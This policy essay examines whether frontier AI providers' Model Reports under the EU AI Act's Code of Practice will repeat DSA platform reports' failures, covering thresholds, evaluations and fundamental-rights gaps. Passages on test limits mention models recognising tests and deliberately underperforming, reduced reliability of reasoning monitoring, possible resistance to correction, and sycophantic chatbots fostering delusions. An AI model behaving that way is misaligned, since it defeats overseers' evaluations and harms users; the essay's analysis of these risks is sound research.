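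The best counterargument is that regulators can fill gaps too. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, a commentary on the December 2024 draft, argues that loose wording in the Act gives the AI Office wide discretion. Its examples concern the Code's legal status, such as whether the Commission could extend it to companies that never signed. But the same reasoning applies to "acceptable" risk, because the AI Office can reject a provider's interpretation of the word. The experts who chaired the safety chapter's drafting also asked the AI Office for continuing guidance and suggested a review about every two years.

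A weakness of this reply is that the Code sets the "state of the art" as its standard for model evaluation, risk modelling and the Framework itself, and a handful of leading companies largely determine what the state of the art is. A regulator that enforces this standard may only be holding those companies to their existing practice, which is close to what Edelman described.

### Legal exposure

Power's theory predicts the defensive drafting that Sullivan described, in which lawyers cut whatever the law did not require. The legal threat was real. Fines under the DSA can reach 6% of worldwide turnover, and by April 2025 the Commission had sent 66 formal requests for information to 23 of the 25 designated services, according to *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act*. Griffin suggests that the Commission may also be cautious, keeping to "safe" readings of the law because a rich company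 can challenge a bolder one in court.

The Code arguably requires riskier admissions than the DSA does. In a Model Report, a provider must describe the limitations of its safeguards and the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for release would fail. After a serious accident, the victims' lawyers could use those pages as evidence against the provider. The Code states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", but its recitals contain no such assurance about Model Reports. A cautious provider might therefore list only very general conditions, such as "a significant change in capabilities".

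Confidentiality keeps Model Reports from campaigners and most litigants, but not from the regulator that can fine providers, so providers still have a reason to be guarded. Article 78 of the Act requires the AI Office to protect what it receives, and the Code asks providers to publish only summaries, where necessary. Defenders of the Code can argue that a provider can therefore be franker than a platform writing for publication. But platforms could also keep material out of their public reports, and the Commission itself had examined the assessment that got Temu into trouble.

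The Temu decision may change the lawyers' advice, since vagueness is no longer safe if saying too little can bring a €200 million fine. The five main reviews can't show whether such fines improve reports, because every report they covered came out before the Temu decision in May 2026.

### Compliance staff and shared templates

Article 41 of the DSA requires each very large platform to have a compliance department that is independent of its other operations. Griffin argues that this separation gives the department some protection from commercial pressure but also lets the rest of the company ignore it more easily. Such departments have few resources of their own. Rewording a content policy takes only policy staff, but improving an automated moderation system takes software engineers, whom every other team also wants. Investors have not rewarded safety work. Several platforms' share prices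 rose in 2023 when they laid off many safety and moderation staff.

The Code is meant to tie risk management more closely to the business. In the Future of Life Institute's copy, Measure 8.1 describes giving the executives who run research or product development responsibility for managing the risks that result. These executives can change or delay a model. Measure 8.2 adds that staff responsible for risk must have appropriate resources, including computing power.

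However, the same arrangement makes another executive responsible for conducting risk assessments, and that executive must not run research or products. This partly recreates the separation in Article 41. The Code also presumes that a signatory with the whole arrangement in place has met the measure, so an organisation chart can count as compliance. Edelman found employers producing such charts. A better reply is that researchers produce the test results that make up much of a Model Report.

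There is less evidence that shared templates did any harm. Griffin reports that platform representatives have said they want an efficient DSA process that builds on their existing systems for business risk and human rights. She expects consultancies to influence how companies comply, and they could carry methods from one client to the next. Safety staff also have professional associations, a journal and an annual conference. But Watolla found that companies used quite different rating scales, and the near-identical reports came from Facebook and Instagram, which have the same owner. This suggests that companies copied their own work more than each other's.

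AI providers' reports are more likely to share a format, because the Code gives every signatory the same list of contents and encourages signatories to share evaluation methods. This could be an improvement, since readers of the platform reports had no common scale for comparing companies. A shared format is harmful only if the text under each heading is so generic that it could describe any model.

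### Thresholds the provider chooses

Platforms set the scales on which they graded themselves, and AI providers get a similar freedom from two measures in the Code.

Measure 4.1 requires each signatory to "describe and justify" how it will decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. For the four specified risks, the provider must define measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. For any other risk, the provider may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The provider must also allow a safety margin, which need only be "appropriate". The measure does not specify a capability level at which a model becomes too dangerous to release.

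Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of how probable and how severe each harm is. The estimate doesn't have to be a number. The Code's examples include a single score, such as "moderate" or "critical", and a pair of ratings, such as "unlikely" probability with "high" impact.

Together the two measures leave much to the provider's judgment. Suppose a company decides that a model reaches its next cyber-offence tier when it can solve 80% of a set of hacking tasks, and allows a safety margin of five points. Its new model solves 70%, so the company rates the risk "moderate" and releases the model with its existing safeguards. An official can easily confirm that the score is below the 75% cutoff, but will find it much harder to tell why the company set the threshold at 80%, whether the tasks resemble real attacks, or what chance of harm "moderate" stands for. If the next model solves 82%, the company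 can revise its Framework to raise the threshold, as long as it records how and why.

The Code does require providers to give reasons at each of these steps. They must justify their tiers, give details of their margin, explain later changes and use state-of-the-art methods to estimate risk. Outsiders can also check a measurable tier. If they ran the same tasks and the model solved 90%, their result could contradict the provider's assessment, whereas no test could disprove TikTok's "Medium". But the AI Office still has to decide whether a justification is good enough, and the Code gives it no clear standard for rejecting one.

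Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, thinks the problem goes deeper than thresholds. Even a purely technical report, she argues, depends on judgements about what "safe" means, which tests are conclusive and when to stop testing. Providers do not have to identify these as judgements, so readers may take them for technical necessities. She gives three examples:

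- OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model to refuse dangerous requests. When the model refuses during a test of its dangerous abilities, the tester can't tell whether it was unable to help or only unwilling. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, preferring to overstate the model's abilities rather than miss one.
- In the same system card, OpenAI reported that it had become harder to monitor the model's reasoning, and that the monitoring was less reliable. It released the model anyway, treating the model's underlying alignment (its disposition to behave as intended) as the main safeguard, and said it would accept no further loss.
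- Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. A few days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators embedded in it.

The refusal example is weak evidence of concealment, because OpenAI chose the more cautious rule and disclosed it. The Code would also require a provider to describe in its Model Report how it scored its tests, though not to justify the scoring rule. The monitoring example is more worrying, because OpenAI itself decided how much loss of oversight was tolerable. The Anthropic example concerns company policy more than the content of any report, and Martino Lena accepts that the company may have made both decisions in good faith.

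Her argument exposes a gap in the forecast. A provider could write specifically about one model, report real findings and publish every score, and readers might still be unable to judge its conclusion. She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points in a model's life where such judgements arise. Providers would record their decisions for each point, and the Office could compare them and challenge outliers, but would not tell providers what to decide. Providers could still fill in the entries with stock phrases, as platforms did under the headings in their risk reports.

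### Recital 118 and the Digital Omnibus

Recital 118 of the AI Act could lead to the same failures more directly, because it presumes that a company's DSA risk work covers the AI built into its platform. A thin platform report that satisfied the DSA could therefore satisfy the AI Act too, unless someone identifies significant systemic risks in the model that the DSA doesn't cover.

Hacker and colleagues think the presumption can work only if companies assess the AI and the platform together. Companies would have to examine how each changes the other's risks and what new risks arise from combining them. Microsoft, for example, would have to examine how AI answers in its search engine, Bing, affect what people find, and how Bing's reach turns a model's errors into a problem for society.

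The route has limits. The DSA's list of risks covers little on weapons, cyber offence or loss of control, so most of these should fall under the exception. The presumption matters more for manipulation, discrimination and false information, which overlap heavily with the DSA. A company that also sells the model separately would presumably still have to submit a Model Report. Recitals are also not binding on their own, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains, although authorities and courts use them to interpret a law's articles.

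The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, has since amended the AI Act. According to a legal briefing also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation gives the AI Office exclusive competence over AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large platform or search engine. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions for some products under other EU safety laws, for certain high-risk systems, and for uses such as law enforcement and border management. The AI Office also gained new powers to investigate.

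These changes determine who supervises the finished systems, not what a company must assess. EU amending laws normally leave the older law's recitals unchanged, so the presumption probably survives, although the Omnibus's 47 recitals could affect how courts apply the presumption. According to Hacker and colleagues, recital 15 of the Commission's original proposal reserved the initial investigation of these hybrid products for the Commission's DSA team. If the Commission follows that order, its officials will check the platform risk report first and may not ask for another document.

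But the Omnibus could also weaken the presumption in practice. The exception in recital 118 depends on someone finding a risk that the DSA doesn't cover, and the AI Office can now look for one by investigating the finished product as well as the model. This partly answers another of Carey's complaints, that the Act puts heavy duties on models but mostly light ones on the systems built from them, where the harm occurs.

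### How strong the causes are

The causal argument can establish at most a tendency for AI providers' reports to repeat the platforms' failures. It shows that providers have the same kinds of incentives as platforms, but not that these incentives are as strong. Other incentives may outweigh a weak one. Platforms and AI providers both fear fines, for example, but providers can send their full reports to the regulator in confidence. Both also choose their own thresholds, but providers must make theirs measurable for the specified risks.

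The theory doesn't make up for this weakness either. Much of the research concerns laws under which compliance disappointed, so it can't show how often vague duties and self-assessment lead to empty reports. Even under the DSA, companies responded differently to the same conditions. LinkedIn, for example, tried to define "systemic".

It is also hard to tell from the platforms' record which cause did the most damage, because companies faced several at once. If the main cause was undefined standards, the Code should produce better reports on the four specified risks, but if it was legal exposure, more detailed standards will help much less. The reports on elections were weak despite the Commission's guidelines, which is evidence against undefined standards as the main cause. But those guidelines did not specify how to measure risk, so the reports may have been empty mainly because the companies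 had measured so little.

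## Whether technical evaluations keep the reports concrete

AI providers have measured far more than the platforms had. The leading companies already test whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and the Code requires signatories to send the results to the AI Office. The optimists' strongest reply to the forecast is that a report full of test results describes a particular model, contains findings and shows the evidence behind its ratings, so claims (a), (b) and (c) should mostly turn out false.

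Supporters made this case in July 2025, when the Code appeared. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter wrote in their statement on the Future of Life Institute's site that the AI Office would receive "unique information about their risk management procedures and results". In AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), Henry Papadatos, who had commented on the drafts, welcomed the Code's requirements that providers model each risk, tracing the steps by which an AI model could lead to harm, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm is. He called this "a major advancement over current practices", since companies had typically only compared test scores with capability thresholds.

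CSET (2025), a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, put more weight on timing. It argued that providers can't relax their standards as a launch approaches because they set their risk tiers in advance. Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, thought the Code's templates and deadlines "leave less room for interpretation" than voluntary commitments do. Prović works at the AI Office, so this is partly an insider's view. None of these supporters was discussing platform risk reports, and all of them wrote before the duties applied, so they could judge the requirements but not how companies would respond to them.

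### What a Model Report must contain

Measure 7.2 of the Code requires the provider to justify its decision to release a model, state the conditions under which that justification would fail, and give details of its safety margins. The provider must also describe how it reached the decision, and whether and how outside evaluators influenced it. This is the closest the Code comes to covering claim (d).

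Measure 7.3 deals with the evidence. Suppose a provider reports that its model answered 60% of a set of virology questions correctly. An official can't tell from this figure whether the model is dangerous, so the provider has to supply more:

- **The tasks and how the provider ran them.** Multiple-choice questions about viruses show less about practical help than questions on why an experiment failed.
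- **How it scored the answers.** If refusals counted as wrong answers, the model may know much more than 60% suggests.
- **How it elicited the model's abilities.** A model that scores 60% in one attempt without tools might score 75% with a search engine and several attempts.
- **Human baselines, where they apply.** A score of 60% is more worrying if practising virologists average 40% than if they average 90%.
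- **Comparisons across model versions and test settings.** These show whether safeguards lowered the score, and by how much.
- **At least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.** Officials can read what the model actually wrote.

Five samples will usually reveal a widespread fault but often miss a rarer one. If a broken tool had spoiled half of the test runs, five random samples would include at least one spoiled run 97% of the time, but if it had spoiled a tenth of them, the chance would be only 41%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and 50 would raise the chance of catching the rarer fault above 99%. The provider must also include any transcripts that materially affected its understanding of a risk.

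The remaining items depend more on interpretation. They include the risk modelling results, the provider's assumptions about how people will use the model, its estimate of each risk, and a comparison between the risk with safeguards and the risk from the fully elicited model.

Platforms had excused missing data partly by saying that the DSA didn't explicitly require it. A signatory to the Code can't use that excuse for its test results. It still decides which results are relevant to understanding a risk, so it could leave out an awkward one. But Measure 10.1 requires it to keep a detailed description of its evaluations and their results, and the AI Office can request that description.

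The timing leaves a larger gap. A provider that uses the 15-business-day delay must send an interim report at once, but that report need only contain the justification under Measure 7.2 and any material changes to the wider risk landscape. The test results can arrive up to three weeks after the model goes on the market. Until then, the AI Office has a conclusion without most of its evidence, much as readers of the platform risk reports did.

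### Rules on rigour and outside evaluators

Appendix 3 of the Code sets three quality requirements for the evaluations. An evaluation has internal validity if its result is accurate for the test itself, for example because the sample is large enough and the questions weren't in the training data. It has external validity if the result is a good proxy for how the model behaves outside the test. It is reproducible if other people can get consistent results using the same data, code and conditions.

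Providers must also elicit the model's abilities at least as well as the people who might misuse it. If a risk scenario involves a skilled criminal group with specialist software, testing the model without such software is not enough. Evaluators need adequate computing power and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The appendix gives 20 business days as an appropriate evaluation period for most risks and methods.

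Besides running its own tests, the provider must have qualified outside evaluators test the model. These evaluators must be financially and operationally independent of the provider and reach their conclusions free from its control. The provider does not need outside evaluators in two situations.

The first is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. It must score no higher than the older model on lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that add no material risk, and the provider must not foresee any materially different way for harm to occur. A cheaper version of a provider's best model could often qualify.

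The other exception applies when the provider searched early and still couldn't appoint a qualified evaluator. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days. The provider must explain the failure in its Model Report and allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could matter most for nuclear weapons, where much of the relevant knowledge is classified and few outsiders are qualified to test a model.

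An outside evaluation can also be genuine but narrow. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced models, evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September 2026. It had access through the company's programming interface for ten business days, half the period in the Code's example, and called its work preliminary. It asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, a question relevant to loss of control, and did not try to verify compliance with any of the company's thresholds. Anthropic paid nothing for the work but could review and edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text. A Model Report that attached this summary would show that outsiders had tested the model, but not that they agreed with Anthropic about where the model stood against the company's thresholds.

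Under the Code, providers must also normally give independent evaluators free access to a model after its release, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Providers usually can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. If they admit enough evaluators, this is a real improvement on the DSA, under which platforms hired their own auditors.

### A biological-risk finding compared with TikTok's "Medium"

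Providers submit Model Reports to the AI Office in confidence, so the nearest public equivalent is a system card. In its 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic measures the model against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which also appear in the framework the company uses to comply with the Code. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

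Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having reached the lower threshold, though it admitted that it was hard to be sure. It concluded that the model had not reached the higher one. The model produced few novel ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, misjudged how reliable its own claims were, and made mistakes that only an expert would catch.

As evidence, the card reports that experts in biology and chemistry worked through catastrophic scenarios with the model and scored its help from 0 to 4 on a published scale. A score of 0 means the model was no more useful than textbooks or a simple web search, 2 means it saved an expert meaningful time, and 4 means it offered rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median score was 2, and no expert gave a 4.

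In a separate exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the biologists were plant-disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' work apart, and the best generalist's team beat one specialist's team on every measure.

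TikTok gave no comparable evidence for its "Medium" on fundamental rights. Judgement still enters into every part of Anthropic's assessment, however:

| Part of the assessment | What a reader can check | What remains judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | Its wording, and whether it changes between models | When helping an expert becomes replacing one |
| Expert scores | The scale, each expert's score, and whether the summary fits them | What each expert counts as a "rare" insight |
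| Crop-disease exercise | The make-up of the teams, the time limit and the ranking | Whether defending a crop resembles developing a weapon |
| Automated tests | The results, which others could try to reproduce with the tests and a suitable version of the model | Which score would be dangerous |
| Weaknesses found | Whether other testers see the same errors | Whether the errors rule out replacing a specialist |
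| Conclusion | Whether the reasons given match the evidence described | Whether those reasons are enough |

The expert scores depend heavily on individual judgement. Two chemists rated the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist (a 3), while another gave it a 0. An average alone would have hidden this disagreement, but Anthropic published the individual scores, so readers can see that the chemistry result is uncertain.

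Outsiders have used the published material. *Review of the CB risk determination*, on the online forum LessWrong, independently reviews the public evidence for the finding on the higher threshold.

The assessment therefore refutes claims (a) and (c) for this risk at this company, and also (b), since the card reports findings at length. It refutes them even though the public card contains less than the Code requires of a Model Report. The comparison doesn't show whether other companies publish anything as full, or whether these tests measure the danger they are supposed to measure.

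### A precise number can measure the wrong thing

A model can contain a great deal of information about viruses without improving a beginner's laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested the effect on laboratory work directly by randomly assigning 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either mid-2025 AI models or the internet alone. Together, the tasks represented the main stages of producing a virus from its genetic material.

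About 5% of people with AI help completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of those without it, which was not a significant difference. Models of that generation had scored well on biology benchmarks, so a report that based its estimate of the danger from novices directly on those scores would probably have overstated it.

But the trial doesn't rule out that the models helped. So few people finished in either group that only a very large effect would have been visible. The novices with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and the researchers' pooled estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range from a moderate reduction to more than a doubling. The models were also more than a year older than Mythos 5.1, and novices are relevant only to Anthropic's lower threshold, because the higher one concerns well-resourced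 teams.

The trial is more useful as evidence about method, because it shows that estimating harm from a test score requires separate evidence, which is expensive to get. Even with 153 people in a laboratory, Hong and colleagues couldn't rule out either a modest benefit or none at all, and most providers will be relying on much less evidence than that.

An earlier Anthropic trial, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), had groups of eight to ten people, who spent up to two days drafting plans to acquire a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, and others had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The trial is better than a quiz because it measures what the model adds to a person's performance, but a good written plan doesn't show that its author could carry it out. With groups this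 small, one or two unusually able participants could also shift the result.

Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, found similar problems across the field. Vanschoren wrote it as an external study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, to help decide which models should count as posing systemic risk. It drew on the Code's third draft, so it did not assess any provider's report. Its findings still matter here because providers can cite the same benchmarks.

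Vanschoren judged the benchmarks for cyber offence to be quite mature and those for harmful manipulation and loss of control to be at an early stage. Many tests cover only a narrow aspect of safety, and many use questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. With few common standards, a company could game a benchmark, or two companies could report scores that weren't comparable. Fixed tests also become obsolete as models improve. He recommended that regulators help define the benchmarks and probably revise them every six months, and that human experts keep probing the models.

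Two of Vanschoren's examples show how far a test can be from the risk it is meant to measure. In OpenAI's MakeMePay benchmark, one AI model tries to persuade another to transfer money. The benchmark gives an exact percentage, but the Code defines harmful manipulation as distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, and a single AI model is a poor substitute for either. For loss of control, he cites METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete in 50% of attempts. A model that can work alone for longer might be harder to supervise, but the measure doesn't show whether it would resist correction or whether anyone would notice.

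A provider could report both numbers accurately, with every detail that Measure 7.3 requires, and still have little evidence about the risk. The Code addresses this by requiring external validity, but the proof it suggests is fairly modest. A provider may document how the test differs from real conditions and how varied its test environments are. Describing how a chatbot differs from a voter doesn't make a score from testing the chatbot informative about voters.

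### Why tests can understate what a model can do

The models helped novices in Hong and colleagues' trial less than benchmark scores would have suggested. But other problems with tests are more dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is.

Weak elicitation is the most ordinary of these, as when a model refuses a question it could have answered. To limit refusals, Anthropic ran most of its biological tests of Mythos 5.1 on an earlier version without the training to refuse dangerous requests. This version still occasionally refused or underperformed, and Anthropic thought some of the weaknesses that experts saw might be more pronounced in it than in the final model. Those weaknesses included poor calibration and a lack of new ideas, which were also among the reasons Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the higher threshold. Part of the argument for safety may therefore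 rest on flaws in the version it tested. Anthropic saw some of the same flaws in other versions, however, so those flaws are not just a side effect of removing the refusal training.

The users' skill matters too. Anthropic's own science fellows, who joined the testing for the first time, found that they needed their expertise to phrase questions that produced useful answers. A team with months to practise might get more from the model than participants could in a 16-hour exercise. The Code requires elicitation to match the abilities of the attackers in each scenario, which is a very demanding standard when the attackers are a well-resourced group developing a new weapon.

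Some models can also recognise that they are being tested. If a model behaves more cautiously during a test, or deliberately underperforms, its score only shows how it behaves when it thinks it is being tested. Under the Code, providers should use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise this risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Test awareness affects loss-of-control tests most, because they depend on how a model chooses to behave when it thinks nobody is checking. Tests of whether a model can answer virology questions are less affected, though a model could also fail those on purpose.

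Tests also become less useful when they are saturated, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer separate a capable model from a more capable one. A saturated test can still support a finding of danger, but not a claim that the latest model is no worse than the last. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, saturated many concrete evaluations, according to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the model's card. Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic risk remained low therefore rested partly on judgement. As models improve, reports can contain more high scores but give officials less information, and assessments depend more on expert panels and exercises that are slower, smaller and harder to repeat.

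Results can also go out of date after release. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological security, regularly gives models 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless, and records which ones they refuse. In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), most models' results stayed flat between early October and early November, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%. This may well have been an improvement, since the prompts were harmless, but it shows that a launch-day description of safeguards can become wrong within weeks. The Code requires a provider to update its Model Report when a material change undermines its reasons for accepting the risk, but the provider can only notice such a change if someone is still measuring.

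### Whether the results constrain the conclusion

However carefully a provider runs its tests, the results constrain its conclusion that a risk is "acceptable" only if some result it might plausibly have got would have ruled that conclusion out.

There is good evidence that tests have affected what Anthropic does. When it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic added stronger protections against weapons misuse because improved test results meant it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education. The company called this precautionary. The tests had removed a reason for thinking the model safe without proving it dangerous, and that was enough to change the safeguards. On this account, claim (d), which predicts the same safeguards with or without an assessment, was false for that release.

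Anthropic has also applied strong protections to models that it found had not crossed a threshold. According to its *System Card* (2026), it gave Mythos 5.1 the expanded restrictions on sensitive biology research that it had chosen for the previous model, Mythos 5, and did the same for Opus 5.5. This reduces the harm if the finding is wrong. It also means that the finding matters less than it appears to, because the restrictions did not depend on it.

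The evidence that evaluation results constrain the finding itself is weaker. In its June 2026 card, *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached the higher threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The platforms rarely made such frank admissions. But the threshold contains no score, so a reader can't tell how much more help the model would have had to give for Anthropic to decide otherwise.

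The next models raised the same problem. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews system cards in detail, quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, released less than two months before. But no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic again found that the model had not crossed the higher threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that the company had not explained what higher number would have met it. He also doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

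His objection is more damaging than a disagreement about the model would be, because he accepts the conclusion. The 15 days and the 3 out of 10 are both real findings, but they support different conclusions. Without a rule for combining them, the company could have given more weight to either.

CSET's argument about tiers set in advance meets this objection only if the tiers are precise and remain fixed. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. A provider can have good reasons to update a threshold, such as a better understanding of what makes these weapons hard to develop. Still, a provider that can revise a threshold between models has more freedom than CSET suggested.

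A numerical threshold can constrain a provider more, as a dispute over Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows. Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 had not crossed it, partly because the company had seen no sustained doubling, due to AI, in the pace of its AI progress. Days before Mowshowitz's review in November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz cited this estimate in rejecting the company's finding on Mythos 5.2. The company and its critics can still disagree because they can measure acceleration differently, but the estimate gave an outsider a definite figure to compare with the company's claim. Nobody has such a figure for the higher biological threshold.

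Papadatos would like regulators eventually to set acceptable levels of risk themselves. He would follow the example of US aviation, where the limit for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours. Aviation regulators can apply that limit using long records of flights and component failures. No comparable record exists for AI-assisted weapons, so a similar figure in a Model Report would rest mostly on assumptions.

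The AI Office could make more immediate use of Measure 7.2, which requires the provider to state when its justification would fail. A provider could write that its finding on biological weapons would no longer hold if the experts' median score reached 3, or if generalist teams matched leading specialists on a task closer to weapons development. Officials could then check the next model's results against those conditions. If the conditions were vague, as a cautious lawyer would prefer, the provider could add any number of test results to the report without any of them threatening its conclusion.

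## Risks that technical tests do not capture

According to the middle position, AI providers will report solid findings on biological weapons and cyber offence, but little of use on discrimination, democratic processes, public mental health and fundamental rights in general. ECNL found that platforms had neglected these risks too. One reason for the prediction is that these harms are often harder to test for. At least as important is that the Code lets a provider decide that it need not test for them.

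### Two tracks in the Code

Under Measure 2.1 in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, the assessment automatically covers the four specified risks, but it covers any other risk only if the provider identifies it as systemic through its own search.

The provider first lists risks that could be systemic, under five broad types: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on the examples in Appendix 1.1, which include risks to privacy, freedom of expression, democratic processes and public mental health, as well as discrimination and sexual images made without consent. The provider then analyses each risk and decides whether it meets the Act's definition of systemic risk.

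When a provider identifies a risk as systemic, it must treat it in much the same way as a risk the Code specifies, by developing scenarios, running tests, estimating probability and severity, and deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The Code requires these steps, including model evaluations, only for risks the provider has identified as systemic, so a provider can reject a risk before anyone has tested the model for it. The Model Report must describe how the provider searched for risks, but the Code does not explicitly require a separate explanation for each rejected risk.

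Serious incidents can also bring these risks into the assessment. A provider has 15 days to report that its model led to serious harm to someone's mental or physical health, or to a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights. It must consider such incidents when it searches for risks, and an incident can require it to update the Model Report.

This route helps most with mental health, where there is often an identifiable victim. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a brief for the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre, mentions sycophantic chatbots, which flatter users and agree with them. In some cases, conversations with them have led to delusions and self-harm. After several such incidents, a provider would find it awkward to leave mental health out of its assessment. This route rarely exposes discrimination, because a rejected job applicant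 usually can't tell that the same application under another name would have succeeded.

### The gap on fundamental rights

Hacker and colleagues call the absence of fundamental rights from the list of specified risks a significant gap. They argue that large-scale discrimination and the systematic production of false information could threaten society as seriously as the listed risks. They acknowledge that the wider search for risks could identify these, but doubt whether providers and the AI Office will consider them in practice.

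They reluctantly read "specific to high-impact capabilities" to mean that the most advanced models must make a risk significantly greater. The evidence against a looser reading is that the AI Office's guidelines assume high-impact capabilities go beyond ordinary text or image generation, and the Code lists narrower capabilities, such as cyber offence. The strict reading widens the gap, because a severe and widespread harm can fall outside the definition of systemic risk if older models cause about as much of it. One example they give is "nudification", in which image models well behind the frontier produce fake sexual pictures of real people.

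The comparison also changes over time. When better models appear, an older one can drop out of the most advanced group, even though people still use it in the same way and with the same risks.

If the Act's requirement of a significant impact on the Union market refers only to economic effects, a provider could set aside harm to people's dignity or to democratic debate as non-commercial. Hacker and colleagues prefer a broader reading, in which the market includes the legal rights that shape it, but they concede that the wording isn't conclusive. In a paper presented in Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP for GPAI*, Theodoros Karathanasis asks whether providers will exploit this kind of ambiguity.

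### The dispute over the list

The Code's first draft named six systemic risks, including large-scale discrimination. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024), the comments of a company that hosts openly shared AI models, argued that the list followed the safety priorities of a few large developers, who would more readily agree to risks they already worked on. Hugging Face wanted more attention to unintended harm from careless deployment, such as a global outage caused by faulty AI-written code. It considered weapons a remote concern and loss of control speculative, and thought manipulation too dependent on context to evaluate usefully in the model alone. It took discrimination more seriously but questioned how that harm relates to anything measurable in a model outside a particular use.

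Hugging Face had an interest in the outcome, since many of its users are small developers who would struggle to pay for specialised tests. Its view of weapons also looks weaker now that Anthropic treats some of its own models as able to help people with basic training make known weapons. But the final list of specified risks fits its suspicion about whose priorities would prevail. Discrimination is the only one of the six original risks missing from that list. Automated AI research has no heading of its own either, but it now falls under loss of control.

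Torchio and Goodger report that the second draft separated systemic risks from "additional risks for consideration", which made assessing large-scale discrimination optional. Critics objected that the Act contained no such hierarchy. The third draft weakened the wording further, to risks for "potential consideration", and critics accused the drafters of putting corporate interests before human rights.

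Companies opposed strict measures on risk and repeatedly said they did not intend to sign the Code. US officials also tried to influence its text. Some experts thought the Code already went further than the Act allowed. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, reported that industry had privileged access to meetings with the Commission. This access gave companies an opportunity to shape the list, but it does not show that they caused the removal of discrimination from it.

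The final version of the Code preserves the distinction between kinds of systemic risk in another form, through its specified list, so Torchio and Goodger were too generous in welcoming it for dropping that distinction. Its real improvement is to make the wider search compulsory. Even they want the AI Office to add discrimination to the list when it next reviews the Code, by 2027 at the latest.

### The case for a short list

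Defenders of the list can reply that a voluntary code can't extend the law it implements. The experts who chaired drafting of the safety chapter asked the Commission to state clearly that the duties apply only to risks specific to frontier capabilities. Hacker and colleagues reluctantly read the Act much the same way, so on this point they disagree mainly with the legislature.

A second reply is that other laws cover the rest. The DSA deals with discrimination and elections on very large platforms, and the AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment. The 2026 amendments to the Act also banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. This reply works well for recruitment software and "nudification" apps but less well for general chatbots. Hacker and colleagues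 point out that many ordinary uses of a chatbot fall outside the high-risk categories, and the DSA's systemic-risk duties apply to a chatbot only when it is, or is part of, a very large service. Even with recruitment software, a firm that builds on someone else's model may be unable to remove a bias already in the model.

The practical argument for a short list is that a provider can assess four risks properly but would assess twenty badly. The platforms' record gives this some support, since TikTok ended up with a single grade for all fundamental rights. Adding discrimination to the list would prevent providers from ignoring it, but would not by itself ensure that anyone measures it. The DSA names non-discrimination among the rights that platforms must assess, and their reports on rights were still thin.

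### Manipulation, a specified risk that resembles platform harms

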